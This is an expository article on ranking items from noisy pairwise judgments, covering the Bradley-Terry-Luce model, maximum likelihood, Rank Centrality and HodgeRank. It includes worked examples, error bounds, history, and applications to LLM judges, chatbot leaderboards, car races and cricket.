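# Spectral and Least-Squares Methods for Ranking from Noisy Pairwise Judgments

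## What does it mean to rank items from noisy pairwise judgments?

Ranking from pairwise comparisons means ordering items when the only evidence is the results of comparing them two at a time. The items may be chess players, wines or a chatbot's answers. The results are noisy because judges change their minds or disagree with each other, and a weaker player sometimes beats a stronger one. A ranking method uses the results to give each item a score, then orders the items by score.

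Choosing between two items is easier than grading each one, and few people could grade forty summaries on a consistent scale. Psychologists and statisticians have studied pairwise judgments since the 1920s, and interest has grown again now that companies use people's choices between two responses to train and rank large language models (LLMs).

The standard way to get scores is maximum likelihood, which picks the scores that make the observed outcomes most probable. Spectral methods such as Rank Centrality take the scores from an eigenvector, a vector whose direction a given matrix leaves unchanged. Least-squares methods such as HodgeRank fit score differences to the observed margins and measure the cyclic inconsistency that remains. All three approaches start from the same data and use the same few definitions.

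### Win counts in, scores out

The input is a table of counts for n items, where c_ij is the number of times item i beat item j. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) sets up chatbot ranking this way, with a second table for ties, which are common when people judge chatbots. The simplest way to handle a tie is to count it as half a win for each item. Much of the table is usually empty, because a hundred items make 4,950 pairs and judging them all is expensive.

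The comparison graph has a node for each item and an edge between any two items that someone has compared. The graph is connected if a path of edges links every pair of items. If it is split into two pieces, more judgments within each piece cannot show whether an item in one is better than an item in the other.

Suppose we have three answers to the same question, A, B and C, and ten comparisons for each pair. A beats B 8 to 2, B beats C 7 to 3, and A beats C 6 to 4. The graph is a triangle, and the majority votes are all consistent with the order A, B, C.

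Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each person's preferences are consistent. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, use the classic example named after Condorcet. A third of the population ranks three responses A, B, C from best to worst, a third ranks them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No scores can agree with all three majorities, since A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. Liu and colleagues also prove that, conversely, if no pair is tied and the majorities contain no cycle, some set of scores agrees with every majority.

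Liu and colleagues found by simulation that about 6% of the possible splits of opinion over three responses produce a cycle. They also proved that if a fixed panel of three or more labellers draw their rankings at random from a certain model, the chance of at least one cycle among the responses approaches certainty as the number of responses grows. This is weaker evidence against scores than it may seem, because the cycles arise from the panel being small. In their model every response has a fixed worth, and an unlimited panel would prefer the worthier response in each pair.

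LLM judges, language models that pick the better of two responses, also rarely produce a cycle in a given triple but often produce one somewhere in a larger set. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples were cyclic, depending on the judge, yet 33% to 50% of documents had at least one cycle. Each document had eight summaries, which form 56 triples, and a cycle in any of them was enough. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports a rate of 1.7% or less, but counts only triples where the judge picked the same winners after the two summaries in each pair swapped places. That filter probably removes many close calls, where one would expect cycles. After reviewing earlier studies, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues conclude in *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) that intransitivity is common among LLM judges and worse for weaker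 ones. One study they cite found more of it between items of similar quality.

Chance produces cycles too. If three items are equally good and a coin flip settles one contest per pair, two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. So a cycle may reflect people's actual preferences or arise by chance from having few comparisons, and we need a model of the noise to tell which.

### The Bradley-Terry-Luce model

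The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model. Each item i has a positive score w_i, and

P(i beats j) = w_i / (w_i + w_j).

In the Bradley-Terry model, an item with twice its opponent's score wins two contests in three. Zermelo devised the model in the 1920s to rate chess players, Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and Luce derived it from an axiom about choice in 1959. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects about two dozen justifications for it. One of the simplest is that odds should multiply. If A is a 2-to-1 favourite over B, and B is a 3-to-1 favourite over C, then A should be a 6-to-1 favourite over C.

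It is often handier to work with the log-score θ_i = log w_i. The same model then reads

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − θ_j)),

an S-shaped curve in the difference between two log-scores. Nothing else about the scores matters. Multiplying every w_i by ten, or adding the same constant to every θ_i, changes no probability, so the data can fix the scores only up to scale. Some convention has to settle the rest. Negahban, Oh and Shah (2012), in *Rank Centrality*, make the w_i sum to one, while others make the θ_i sum to zero. Ratios of scores mean the same under either convention, and so does the dynamic range, the ratio of the largest score to the smallest.

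The BTL model is a drastic simplification. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that n items have n(n − 1)/2 win probabilities, which BTL describes with only n − 1 free numbers. For a hundred items, that is 99 numbers in place of 4,950. The model cannot represent a cycle like rock-paper-scissors, and it does not fit the three answers exactly either. Their observed odds are 4 to 1 for A over B and 7 to 3 for B over C. Under BTL, the odds for A over C should be the product of these, about 9.3 to 1, but the observed odds are only 1.5 to 1. The standard analysis also assumes that outcomes are independent and that the choice of pairs is unrelated to the items' quality.

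### Maximum likelihood

Under BTL, maximum likelihood means choosing the log-scores that maximise

Σ c_ij log [1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − θ_j))],

where the sum runs over every ordered pair. This is logistic regression, the workhorse method for yes-or-no outcomes. Each comparison is a row of data with +1 in one item's column, −1 in the other's and 0 everywhere else, and the fitted coefficients are the log-scores. The function has no false peaks, so ordinary software can climb to the top.

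At the top, every item's expected number of wins equals its actual number, as Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, explain. Answer A won 14 of its 20 comparisons, B won 9 and C won 7. For A the equation is therefore

10 w_A/(w_A + w_B) + 10 w_A/(w_A + w_C) = 14,

and B and C have equations of the same form. Zermelo's way of solving them is to start with any scores and update each one repeatedly. The new score is the item's wins divided by the sum of 1/(w_i + w_j) over all its comparisons; then one rescales so that the scores sum to one. Starting from equal scores, the first round gives 0.467, 0.300 and 0.233, which are just the shares of all wins. The second gives 0.509, 0.281 and 0.210. The rounds settle at

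w_A = 0.537, w_B = 0.264, w_C = 0.199,

or, as log-scores that sum to zero, 0.568, −0.142 and −0.425. The dynamic range is about 2.7.

| Pair | Observed share of wins | Share under the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| B over C | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| A over C | 0.60 | 0.73 |

Each fitted share differs from the observed share by 0.13. A won 1.3 more contests against B than the fit predicts, B won 1.3 more against C, and C won 1.3 more against A. These differences cancel for each item because the equations match every item's total wins. A share based on ten comparisons typically differs from the true rate by around 0.15, so differences of this size don't show that BTL is wrong.

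When the number of comparisons for each pair is fixed, the likelihood depends on the outcomes only through each item's total wins. Suppose A had beaten B 10 to 0, B had beaten C 9 to 1, and C had beaten A 6 to 4. The majorities now form a cycle, but the totals are still 14, 9 and 7, so the maximum-likelihood scores are the same as before and don't show whether the record contains a cycle.

### When there is no finite answer

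Sometimes no finite scores maximize the likelihood. *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (Glickman, 2026) gives a two-player example in which one player wins all five games. The maximum-likelihood win probability is 1, which under BTL requires an infinite difference in log-scores. The same happens with any item that never loses, because raising its score always makes the record more probable.

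In 1957, Lester Ford found that a finite and unique solution exists if and only if, however the items are divided into two groups, each group contains an item that has beaten some item in the other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates this using a graph with an arrow from i to j whenever i has beaten j at least once. The condition holds if one can follow arrows from any item to any other, so it fails when an undefeated item has no incoming arrow. Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, stress that a connected comparison graph is necessary but not enough, since an undefeated item may have been compared with every other item.

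After a failure, Butler and Whelan's procedure can still complete part of the analysis. It finds the pairs whose fitted probability is 0 or 1, sets those contests aside, and estimates finite scores within the groups that remain.

The more common repair is regularisation, which adds a mild pull towards equal scores. Ridge regularisation subtracts λ Σ θ_i² from the log-likelihood, where λ sets the strength of the pull. As a score grows, the penalty eventually outweighs the gain in log-likelihood, so the score stays finite. Glickman describes a similar method that is easier to picture, which adds a fraction of a win to each side of every pair. With half a win each, the 5–0 record becomes 5.5 to 0.5, and the estimated win probability drops from 1 to about 0.92. Half a win is the appropriate choice if the analyst thinks a single victory, with nothing else known, implies a 75% chance of winning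 the next contest.

Regularisation can mislead because it gives every item a score even when the comparisons don't determine a full ranking. If the comparison graph has two disconnected pieces, a ridge penalty centres the scores in each piece on zero. The ranking will then interleave the two groups as if their average quality were equal, though no judge compared an item from one group with an item from the other.

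### The shape of the comparison graph

Suppose twenty chatbots form two groups of ten, with many comparisons inside each group but only one compared pair between the groups. The graph is connected, but the estimated difference in level between the groups depends entirely on that pair. An error in its result shifts all ten scores in one group relative to the other.

An eigenvalue of the graph Laplacian measures this kind of weakness. The Laplacian is the matrix of node degrees minus the matrix of edge weights. If every edge has weight 1, the diagonal contains each item's number of opponents, and the entry for any two items that have met is −1. Multiplying the Laplacian on both sides by the vector of log-scores θ gives the sum of (θ_i − θ_j)² over all compared pairs. Its smallest eigenvalue (the factor by which a matrix stretches an eigenvector) is always zero, because shifting every score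 by the same amount changes no difference. The second-smallest measures how strongly the comparisons constrain the scores in the direction they constrain least, apart from that common shift. It is 3 for the triangle of A, B and C, and falls to 1 if the comparisons between A and C are removed, leaving a chain.

The spectral gap captures the same idea through a random walk. Negahban and colleagues use a walk that moves from each item to a randomly chosen opponent. The largest eigenvalue of the walk's matrix is 1, and the gap is 1 minus the second-largest eigenvalue in absolute value. In the example of the twenty chatbots, the walk rarely crosses the single bridge between the two groups, so it takes a long time to spread over both and the gap is small.

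Most of the theory assumes that the pairs are chosen at random. In the Erdős–Rényi model, each pair enters the graph independently with probability p. *Spectral Method and Regularized MLE Are Both Optimal for Top-K Ranking* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2017) uses this model and compares every chosen pair L times, for a total of about n²pL/2 comparisons. Random graphs of this kind seldom have bottlenecks, but if p falls below about log n/n, some item will almost surely have no opponents. For a hundred items, the threshold is about 4.6% of pairs, or 228 of the 4,950. Bong and Rinaldo show that Ford's condition also very probably holds on such graphs when n is large, provided that the dynamic range is small compared with np/log n. Real comparison graphs are often clumpier, with some items compared much more often than others.

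### What counts as a good estimate

Average error is the typical distance between an estimated score and the true one, usually measured as the square root of the mean squared error. Entrywise error is the largest error in any single score. If 99 of 100 log-scores are right and one is off by 1, the average error is 0.1 but the entrywise error is 1. Someone who wants the general picture may not care about one bad score, but it could belong to the item at the top of the list.

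Often only the top items matter. Top-K recovery means identifying exactly the set of the K best items, in any order. The hardest items to separate are those in places K and K + 1, so Chen and colleagues measure difficulty by the gap between their scores, divided by the largest score. If the fitted scores of the three answers were the true scores, this figure would be 0.51 for identifying the best answer and 0.12 for identifying the best two. Recovery is guaranteed if the entrywise error, meaning the largest error in any single score, is less than half the gap between the two scores, but a small average error does not guarantee it.

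### Responses or whole models as items

In work on AI, the items may be single responses. Preference data record which of two responses to a prompt a person or an LLM judge chose, and developers use these data to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. The usual training objective is the BTL likelihood, but the comparison graph can be highly disconnected. Fang and colleagues list HH-RLHF, a public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, with 160,000 comparisons and 320,000 responses. Its graph consists of separate pairs, and Ford's condition fails for every pair. Training still works because the reward model computes every score from the text with one shared function, so a judgment on one prompt affects scores on others. Methods that fit a separate score for each response need several responses to the same prompt and enough comparisons to connect them.

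The items may also be whole AI models. The same list includes Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two chatbots' answers, with 136,000 comparisons among 53 models, an average of about a hundred per possible pair. With that much data, infinite scores are a minor concern. Interpreting a model's score is harder, because the votes behind it come from different people asking about different things.

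## How does Rank Centrality turn comparisons into scores?

Rank Centrality scores items with a random walk on the comparison graph. At each step, the walker picks an opponent of the current item and tends to move there if that opponent usually beat the current item. An item's score is the share of time the walker spends on it in the long run, which is higher for items that beat many others or beat strong ones. In *Iterative Ranking from Pair-wise Comparisons*, Negahban, Oh and Shah (2012) wanted a method that runs without a model but does as well as maximum likelihood when the BTL model holds.

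### Building the walk

Let f_ij be the fraction of comparisons between i and j that i won, and let d_max be the largest number of opponents any item has. The algorithm has three steps.

1. For every compared pair, set the probability of moving from i to j to P_ij = f_ji / d_max. This is the fraction that j won against i, divided by the maximum degree. Pairs that never met get 0.
2. Give each item a self-loop, a chance of staying put, equal to whatever probability is left over. Each row of the matrix P then sums to one.
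3. Start with any shares that sum to one, and update them repeatedly. The new share of item j is the sum, over all items i, of i's share times P_ij. Stop when the shares no longer change.

The updating is called power iteration. It ends at the stationary distribution, which is an eigenvector of P with eigenvalue 1.

Take the three answers again, where A beat B 8 to 2, B beat C 7 to 3 and A beat C 6 to 4. B won 0.2 of its comparisons with A, and each answer has two opponents, so the walker moves from A to B with probability 0.10. The full matrix is:

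| From | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Starting from equal shares, one update gives 0.467, 0.300 and 0.233, as Zermelo's first round did, because every answer has the same number of opponents and comparisons. The next update gives 0.517, 0.263 and 0.220. The shares settle at

π_A = 0.540, π_B = 0.239, π_C = 0.221.

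The walker can step from i to j only if j has beaten i at least once, so it can travel from any item to any other exactly when Ford's condition holds. If an item is undefeated, the condition fails and the walker can't leave that item once it arrives. That item can end up with the entire score while every other item gets zero.

### Why the walk returns the BTL scores

Suppose there are so many comparisons that each fraction f_ji equals the BTL probability w_j/(w_i + w_j). Multiplying the chance of a move from i to j by the score of i gives

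w_i P_ij = w_i w_j / [d_max (w_i + w_j)] = w_j P_ji.

The middle expression stays the same when i and j are swapped, so the two ends are equal. This equality is called detailed balance. If many walkers are spread over the items in proportion to the scores, then at every step as many move from i to j as from j to i. Each item's share of the walkers therefore stays the same, which means the scores are stationary. If the comparison graph is connected, the walk has only one stationary distribution, so it settles on the scores regardless of which pairs the judges compared.

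The proof works only because every item has the same divisor, d_max. Self-loops make this possible by absorbing the unused probability in each row. If the walker always left its current item and each row were scaled separately to sum to one, each item would have its own divisor and the two sides of the equation would no longer match.

### Where the scores part from maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood gave the three answers scores of 0.537, 0.264 and 0.199. Rank Centrality puts them in the same order, but with B and C much closer together.

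To see why, compare the equations that the two methods solve. When the walk has settled, arrivals at an item equal departures from it, so for each item i

Σ_j (f_ij w_j − f_ji w_i) = 0.

With the same number of comparisons for every pair, the maximum-likelihood equations rearrange to

Σ_j (f_ij w_j − f_ji w_i) / (w_i + w_j) = 0.

The only difference is the division by w_i + w_j. With exact BTL probabilities every bracket is zero, so the weights don't matter and the methods agree. With real data the brackets are not zero. A random error in f_ij enters its bracket multiplied by w_i + w_j, and maximum likelihood divides that factor out again. Rank Centrality leaves it in, which gives more say to contests involving high scorers. C's four wins over A therefore count for more than they do under maximum likelihood, and B's 7–3 record against C counts for less. (Putting the missing weights into the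 walk and repeating it leads back to the maximum-likelihood scores, which is the basis of one later variant.)

If all items are equally good, the weights are the same for every pair, and leaving them out does not make the estimates less precise. Selby (2024), in *PageRank and the Bradley-Terry model*, proved a version of this for two designs, a round robin and a ring in which each item is compared only with its two neighbours. In both, with equal abilities and many comparisons, the logarithms of the scores that solve the walk's equation have the same variances as the maximum-likelihood estimates.

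Unlike maximum likelihood, Rank Centrality also gives different scores for the earlier cyclic record, where A beat B 10 to 0, B beat C 9 to 1, and C beat A 6 to 4.

| Answer | Maximum likelihood, either record | Rank Centrality, original record | Rank Centrality, cyclic record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.537 | 0.540 | 0.528 |
| B | 0.264 | 0.239 | 0.213 |
| C | 0.199 | 0.221 | 0.260 |

On the cyclic record, C moves ahead of B because C beat the top answer and B never did, even though B beat C nine times out of ten. Under BTL, only the win totals matter, so the swap is a response to noise. If BTL is wrong, it may well make sense to reward a win over a strong opponent, but the results no longer estimate BTL scores.

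### When the data do not fit BTL

If the win probabilities don't follow BTL, the walk still settles and gives every item a score, but detailed balance fails and more walkers go one way round a loop than the other. Selby describes a test for this called Kolmogorov's criterion, which multiplies the probabilities of the moves round a triangle in each direction and compares the products. For the original record, A to B to C to A gives 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.0045, while A to C to B to A gives 0.20 × 0.35 × 0.40 = 0.028. Under exact BTL the products would be equal. The settled walk has a net flow from A to C to B and back to A of about 0.042 of the walkers on each link at every step. With ten comparisons a pair, noise alone could produce a flow of that size, and the scores don't show the flow, whatever its cause.

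The failure can put items in the wrong order even with unlimited data and no cycle among the majorities. Suppose A beats B 95% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time, and A beats C 55% of the time. Every majority agrees with the order A, B, C. When all pairs are compared equally often, maximum likelihood also gives this order, because it ranks items by total wins. Rank Centrality instead places C above B, with scores of 0.593 for A, 0.225 for C and 0.182 for B. The walk spends most of its time at A, and from there it moves to C nine times as often as to B.

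Rajkumar and Agarwal proved in *A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data* (2014) that Rank Centrality converges to an optimal ranking if the win probabilities satisfy BTL or a related reversibility condition. They proved the same for maximum likelihood under a "low-noise" condition that is strictly more general than BTL. This is a little odd, because maximum likelihood assumes BTL, while Negahban and colleagues call Rank Centrality "model independent". The random walk can be run without assuming a model, but its scores have their intended meaning only when something close to BTL holds.

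### A century of eigenvector rankings

Ranking by eigenvector began with chess. *Spectral Ranking* (Vigna, 2009) recounts that the Austrian player Oscar Gelbfuhs proposed in 1873 to score each player by adding up the scores of the opponents he had beaten, plus half the scores of those he had drawn with, and then to repeat the sum with the new scores. Edmund Landau noticed in 1895 that the final order could depend on the number of repetitions. He instead looked for scores that another round would only rescale, which form an eigenvector of the table of results. In 1915 he gave an example, from his correspondence with Oskar Perron, in which small changes in the results led to a paradoxical ranking. Teh-Hsing Wei independently rediscovered the method in a 1952 thesis, and it became known as Kendall–Wei ranking after Maurice Kendall discussed it in 1955. James Keener applied the same idea to American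 football in the 1990s.

Landau's eigenvector does not return BTL scores, even from perfect data. If three items have scores in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1, their true shares are 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14, but the eigenvector of their exact win probabilities has shares of about 0.45, 0.33 and 0.22. The order is right, but the best item's score is about twice the worst item's instead of four times.

The method of turning a table of results into a random walk came from sociology. *Axioms for Centrality* (2013) describes how John Seeley, in 1949, took a table of which children in a group liked which others and divided each row by its sum. PageRank, the method behind Google's original search engine, follows links between web pages in the same way. Applied to comparisons, this method produces the walker that always leaves its current item. Selby shows that, with exact BTL data, the walker's long-run share of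 time at an item is the item's score multiplied by its number of losses, so an item can raise its share by being compared more often. Dividing the share by the number of losses recovers the score. PageRank also makes the walker jump to a random page, with a probability usually set at 15%, and this is harder to undo because the jumps destroy the detailed balance on which the link with BTL depends.

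The equation behind Rank Centrality predates the name. According to Selby, Henry Daniels's "fair scores" for tournaments (1969) and Pinski and Narin's "influence weights" for scientific journals (1976) also divide by the losses in this way. They use counts of wins where Rank Centrality uses fractions, which makes no difference if every pair has the same number of comparisons. Hamilton and colleagues believe that Daniels was also the first to document the connection with the Bradley-Terry model. In 2001 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed several random walks for merging rankings, and Negahban and colleagues acknowledge that one of them, MC3, is the same as theirs.

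Rank Centrality's matrix improves on those of Landau, Wei and PageRank because its eigenvector equals the BTL scores when the data are exact. The matrix was already known in 2012, when Rank Centrality added a bound on the error for cases where judges compare only some of the pairs, a limited number of times each.

### The error theorem

The theorem assumes that BTL holds and that every compared pair has L comparisons. The bound depends on three properties of the problem:

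- b, the dynamic range;
- κ, the largest number of opponents divided by the smallest;
- ξ, the spectral gap of the walk that ignores results and moves to a random opponent.

If L is at least a constant times 1 + b⁵κ² log n/(d_max ξ²), then with high probability

‖π − w‖ / ‖w‖ ≤ C · (b^(5/2) κ / ξ) · √( log n / (L d_max) ).

Here C is a constant, the true scores w sum to one, and ‖·‖ is Euclidean length. The left side measures average error, not entrywise error. Making four times as many comparisons per pair halves the bound. Halving the spectral gap doubles it, so a bottleneck in the comparison graph, which shrinks the gap, can make the bound much larger.

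The proof treats the observed matrix P as the exact BTL matrix plus noise, and each factor in the bound comes from a specific step.

Each entry of the noise matrix is the error in an observed fraction divided by d_max. Because errors for different pairs are independent, results on sums of random matrices show that the noise matrix can stretch a vector by a factor of at most about √(log n/(L d_max)).

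The exact matrix satisfies detailed balance, so a suitable rescaling makes it symmetric, and all its eigenvalues are real. Each step of the exact walk shrinks the distance to the true scores by a fixed factor, while the noise adds a little new error. Apart from a small correction, the accumulated error is at most √b times the noise divided by the spectral gap of the exact walk, where the factor √b comes from the rescaling. The argument has to start from the exact matrix because the observed matrix need not have real eigenvalues. For the three answers, the observed matrix has eigenvalues 1 and the complex pair 0.25 ± 0.05i.

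The remaining term, the spectral gap of the exact walk, depends on the unknown scores. Negahban and colleagues compare the exact walk with the walk that ignores results, and find that the exact walk's gap is at least ξ/(b²κ). Multiplying √b by b²κ/ξ gives the factor b^(5/2)κ/ξ in the theorem.

The conference version by Negahban and colleagues covered only randomly chosen pairs and had b³ in place of b^(5/2). The bound is simpler on Erdős–Rényi graphs. If np is at least a large enough multiple of log n, then with high probability κ is at most 3, ξ is at least 1/2, and the error is at most a constant times b^(5/2) √(log n/(Lnp)). The total number of comparisons needed grows as n times a power of log n, and later analyses sharpened this.

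Negahban and colleagues also proved that no method can guarantee an error below a constant times (b − 1)/(b + 1) · 1/√(Lnp). For a fixed dynamic range b, this matches their upper bound except for a factor of √(log n). But the two bounds depend very differently on b. The lower bound's factor of (b − 1)/(b + 1) never exceeds 1, while the upper bound's factor of b^(5/2) is about 316 when the best item's score is ten times the worst's.

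### Simulated data

The experiments suggest that the upper bound is pessimistic. Negahban and colleagues generated BTL data for 400 items with a dynamic range of 10, ran four methods, and averaged the results over 20 random instances. In one set of runs, each item had about 60 opponents and the number of comparisons per pair varied. In another, each pair had 32 comparisons and the number of opponents varied. They measured error by counting the pairs ranked in the wrong order, giving more weight to pairs whose scores were further apart.

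Rank Centrality did about as well as maximum likelihood, and its error fell in proportion to 1/√L, as the theorem predicts. The two simpler methods had errors that stayed above zero however many times each pair was compared. One ranks items by the fraction of comparisons they win, which penalises items that face strong opponents. The other uses the top eigenvector of a matrix of win ratios. This works if every pair has been compared, but otherwise it also favours items that are well connected in the comparison graph.

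A further simulation compared the errors in the scores with the Cramér–Rao bound, the theoretical minimum error for any unbiased estimator. It again started with 400 items, about 60 opponents each, 32 comparisons per pair and a dynamic range of 10, then varied the last three one at a time. The curves for Rank Centrality, maximum likelihood and the bound were almost indistinguishable throughout. The match is impressive, although the bound doesn't strictly apply to either method because both are slightly biased.

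It also goes well beyond what the theorem can explain. The theorem requires Lnp to be at least a large multiple of b⁵ log n. At the baseline, b⁵ log n is about 600,000 and Lnp is only 1,920. The simulations drew all their data from the BTL model, so they don't test how well the method works when that model is wrong.

### A poll, car races and cricket

Negahban and colleagues tested Rank Centrality on real judgments from a Washington Post poll conducted in the winter of 2010–11. Visitors saw random pairs from a list of 67 political figures and institutions and chose which had had the worse year. Every pair had data. The researchers deleted pairs at random, ranked the list from the remaining data with each method, and measured how far each entry moved from its place in that method's full-data ranking. Entries moved less under Rank Centrality than when ranked by fraction of wins. This is evidence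 that Rank Centrality is more stable, but it doesn't show that it is more accurate, because nobody knows the true order.

The car races show a serious weakness of plain Rank Centrality, which can score drivers too highly when they have entered few races. In the 2002 season of NASCAR, the American stock-car series, some drivers entered all 36 races and others only one. The method put P. J. Jones first with 18% of the total score and Scott Pruett second with 9%. Each had entered a single race and finished fourth, so he had lost to only three drivers and the walker had few ways to leave him. Mark Martin, whose average finish of 12.17 was the best among the top drivers who ran the full season, came fifth.

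Regularisation mostly fixed this. Martin and Tony Stewart then took the top two places under both methods, and Jones dropped to 11th under Rank Centrality and 23rd under maximum likelihood. At the other end, Morgan Shepherd had an average finish of 41.2 over five races. Plain Rank Centrality placed him 78th, above drivers with one or two bad races, and the regularised version moved him down to 83rd and last.

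The cricket data cover 362 one-day internationals among 16 national teams in 2012. Scotland and England both won 60% of their matches, but Scotland played 15 and England 60. Without regularisation, Rank Centrality ranked England third and Scotland twelfth. Negahban and colleagues attribute such departures from the win rate to the method giving more credit for beating strong opponents. With regularisation, England rose to first and Scotland to seventh, and the top seven teams were in the same order as under regularised maximum likelihood. Regularisation changed the scores far more than the order, reducing the ratio of the best team's score to the worst team's from about 600 to 2.6.

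## How does HodgeRank separate a ranking from cycles?

Maximum likelihood and Rank Centrality give each item a score, but the scores don't show how much of the comparison data they fail to explain. HodgeRank also measures this unexplained part, which consists entirely of cycles. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) proposed the method in *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory* for data such as film ratings, where most people have rated only a few items and some items have far more ratings than others. The name comes from Hodge theory, a branch of geometry, but the version for rankings needs only linear algebra.

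### Fitting scores to margins

The margin Y_ij measures how far i came out ahead of j. It is negative if i did worse, and Y_ji = −Y_ij. The simplest margin is the share of their comparisons that i won minus the share that j won. Among the three answers, A beat B 8 to 2, so A's margin over B is 0.6. B's margin over C is 0.4, and A's over C is 0.2. The margins on all the compared pairs form an edge flow, like currents running along the edges of the comparison graph from winners to losers.

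HodgeRank chooses the scores s_i that minimise

Σ m_ij (s_i − s_j − Y_ij)²,

where m_ij is the number of comparisons between i and j, and the sum runs over all compared pairs. (A variant that adds up absolute errors instead of squares is less sensitive to a few wild margins.) At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each score is zero, which gives one equation per item:

Σ_j m_ij (s_i − s_j) = Σ_j m_ij Y_ij.

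The left side is the graph Laplacian, with the numbers of comparisons as edge weights, multiplied by the scores. The right side is the item's wins minus its losses. For the three answers, the equations are

20 s_A − 10 s_B − 10 s_C = 8,
−10 s_A + 20 s_B − 10 s_C = −2,
−10 s_A − 10 s_B + 20 s_C = −6.

They add up to 0 = 0, so they fix the scores only up to a common shift. If the scores sum to zero, the first equation becomes 30 s_A = 8, and the solution is

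s_A = 0.267, s_B = −0.067, s_C = −0.200.

With these margins, a unique solution exists whenever the comparison graph is connected. No margin exceeds 1, so even an undefeated item gets a finite score and Ford's condition is unnecessary. *Likelihood-Free Significant Rankability Test through Hodge Projection* (Luo and Liu, 2026) gives an example with five items and no upsets, in which maximum likelihood has no finite solution but the least-squares scores run from 0.65 down to −0.80.

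### Complete data and the Borda count

If every pair has the same number of comparisons, each item's score is its total margin divided by n. For A, that is (0.6 + 0.2)/3 = 0.267. The items are then ranked by total wins, as under maximum likelihood.

Jiang and colleagues point out that this is the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. Each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked lower, and candidates are ranked by their total points. HodgeRank extends the rule to data with missing pairs, where a plain average would reward items that happened to face weak opponents.

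HodgeRank also has the Borda count's best-known weakness, which is that an item can beat every rival and still not come first. Suppose A beats both B and C by 6 to 4, while B beats C 10 to 0. A's score is (0.2 + 0.2)/3 = 0.133, and B's is (−0.2 + 1)/3 = 0.267. B comes first because it beat C by so much. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the size of a win should count. Kemeny's rule, which picks the order that contradicts the fewest judgments, would put A first, but finding that order is computationally intractable for large sets of items.

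### What the scores leave over

Each fitted margin is the difference between the pair's two scores. The table lists the pairs in one direction around the triangle, so the last row shows C's margin over A.

| Pair | Observed margin | Fitted margin | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.600 | 0.333 | 0.267 |
| B over C | 0.400 | 0.133 | 0.267 |
| C over A | −0.200 | −0.467 | 0.267 |

In the remainder, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 0.267. No scores could reproduce any of this, because score differences around a triangle always cancel, as in (s_A − s_B) + (s_B − s_C) + (s_C − s_A) = 0. The observed margins add up to 0.8, and 0.267 is each edge's equal share of that total.

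The squares of the observed margins sum to 0.560. The fitted margins account for 0.347 of this, and the cyclic remainder accounts for 0.213. The gradient share is the fitted part divided by the total, here 62%. The other 38% is cyclic, even though every majority is consistent with the order A, B, C.

HodgeRank can also distinguish two records that maximum likelihood could not. The earlier cyclic record has the same win totals and HodgeRank scores, but the triangle sum rises from 0.8 to 2.0 and the gradient share falls to 21%.

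The two parts add up exactly because they are perpendicular, in the sense that makes Pythagoras's theorem apply. Write R_ij for the remainder. The equations for the scores say that Σ_j m_ij R_ij = 0 for every item, so that as much of the remainder flows into an item as out of it. Multiply each of these equations by s_i and add them all up. Each edge appears twice, once with s_i R_ij and once with s_j R_ji, which is −s_j R_ij. The result is

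Σ m_ij (s_i − s_j) R_ij = 0,

summed over compared pairs. So the fitted flow and the remainder are perpendicular, and their weighted squares add up to the weighted square of the data. A flow with no net inflow or outflow anywhere can only run in loops, which is why the remainder is entirely cyclic.

### Triangles and longer loops

HodgeRank then splits the remainder according to the loops it runs in. Assume for simplicity that every compared pair has the same number of comparisons. The curl part is as much of the remainder as one can build by sending constant amounts round triangles of compared items. The harmonic part is the rest. It is perpendicular to every such circulation, which just means that its margins add up to zero round every triangle. (With unequal numbers of comparisons, the constant amount is the margin times m_ij.) The full decomposition is

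observed margins = gradient + curl + harmonic,

where "gradient" is the name for the part that score differences explain. All three parts are perpendicular to each other.

*Hodge Laplacians on Graphs* (Lim, 2015) illustrates the difference with two small graphs. In a triangle where A beats B by 2, B beats C by 2 and C beats A by 2, every item has one win and one loss of the same size, so all scores are zero. The margins around the triangle sum to 6, and the whole flow is curl.

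If A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, again by 2 each time, and nobody has compared A with C or B with D, the comparisons form a square with no triangles. Curl is defined on triangles, so it is zero here even though the margins around the square add up to 8. The flow isn't a gradient either, since the scores would have to drop by 8 around the square and still return to where they began, so it is harmonic.

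If someone then compares A with C and finds them tied, the diagonal divides the square into two triangles, each with a sum of 4. The original loop is now the sum of a circulation of 2 around each triangle, and the two circulations cancel on the diagonal. The same four results have changed from purely harmonic to purely curl, because the label depends on which pairs were compared.

A harmonic loop makes a ranking fragile. Removing the comparison between D and A from the square leaves a chain with A first and D last. Removing the one between A and B instead puts B first and A last. Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2017) warn in *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* that deleting suitable comparisons can make any item on such a loop the winner.

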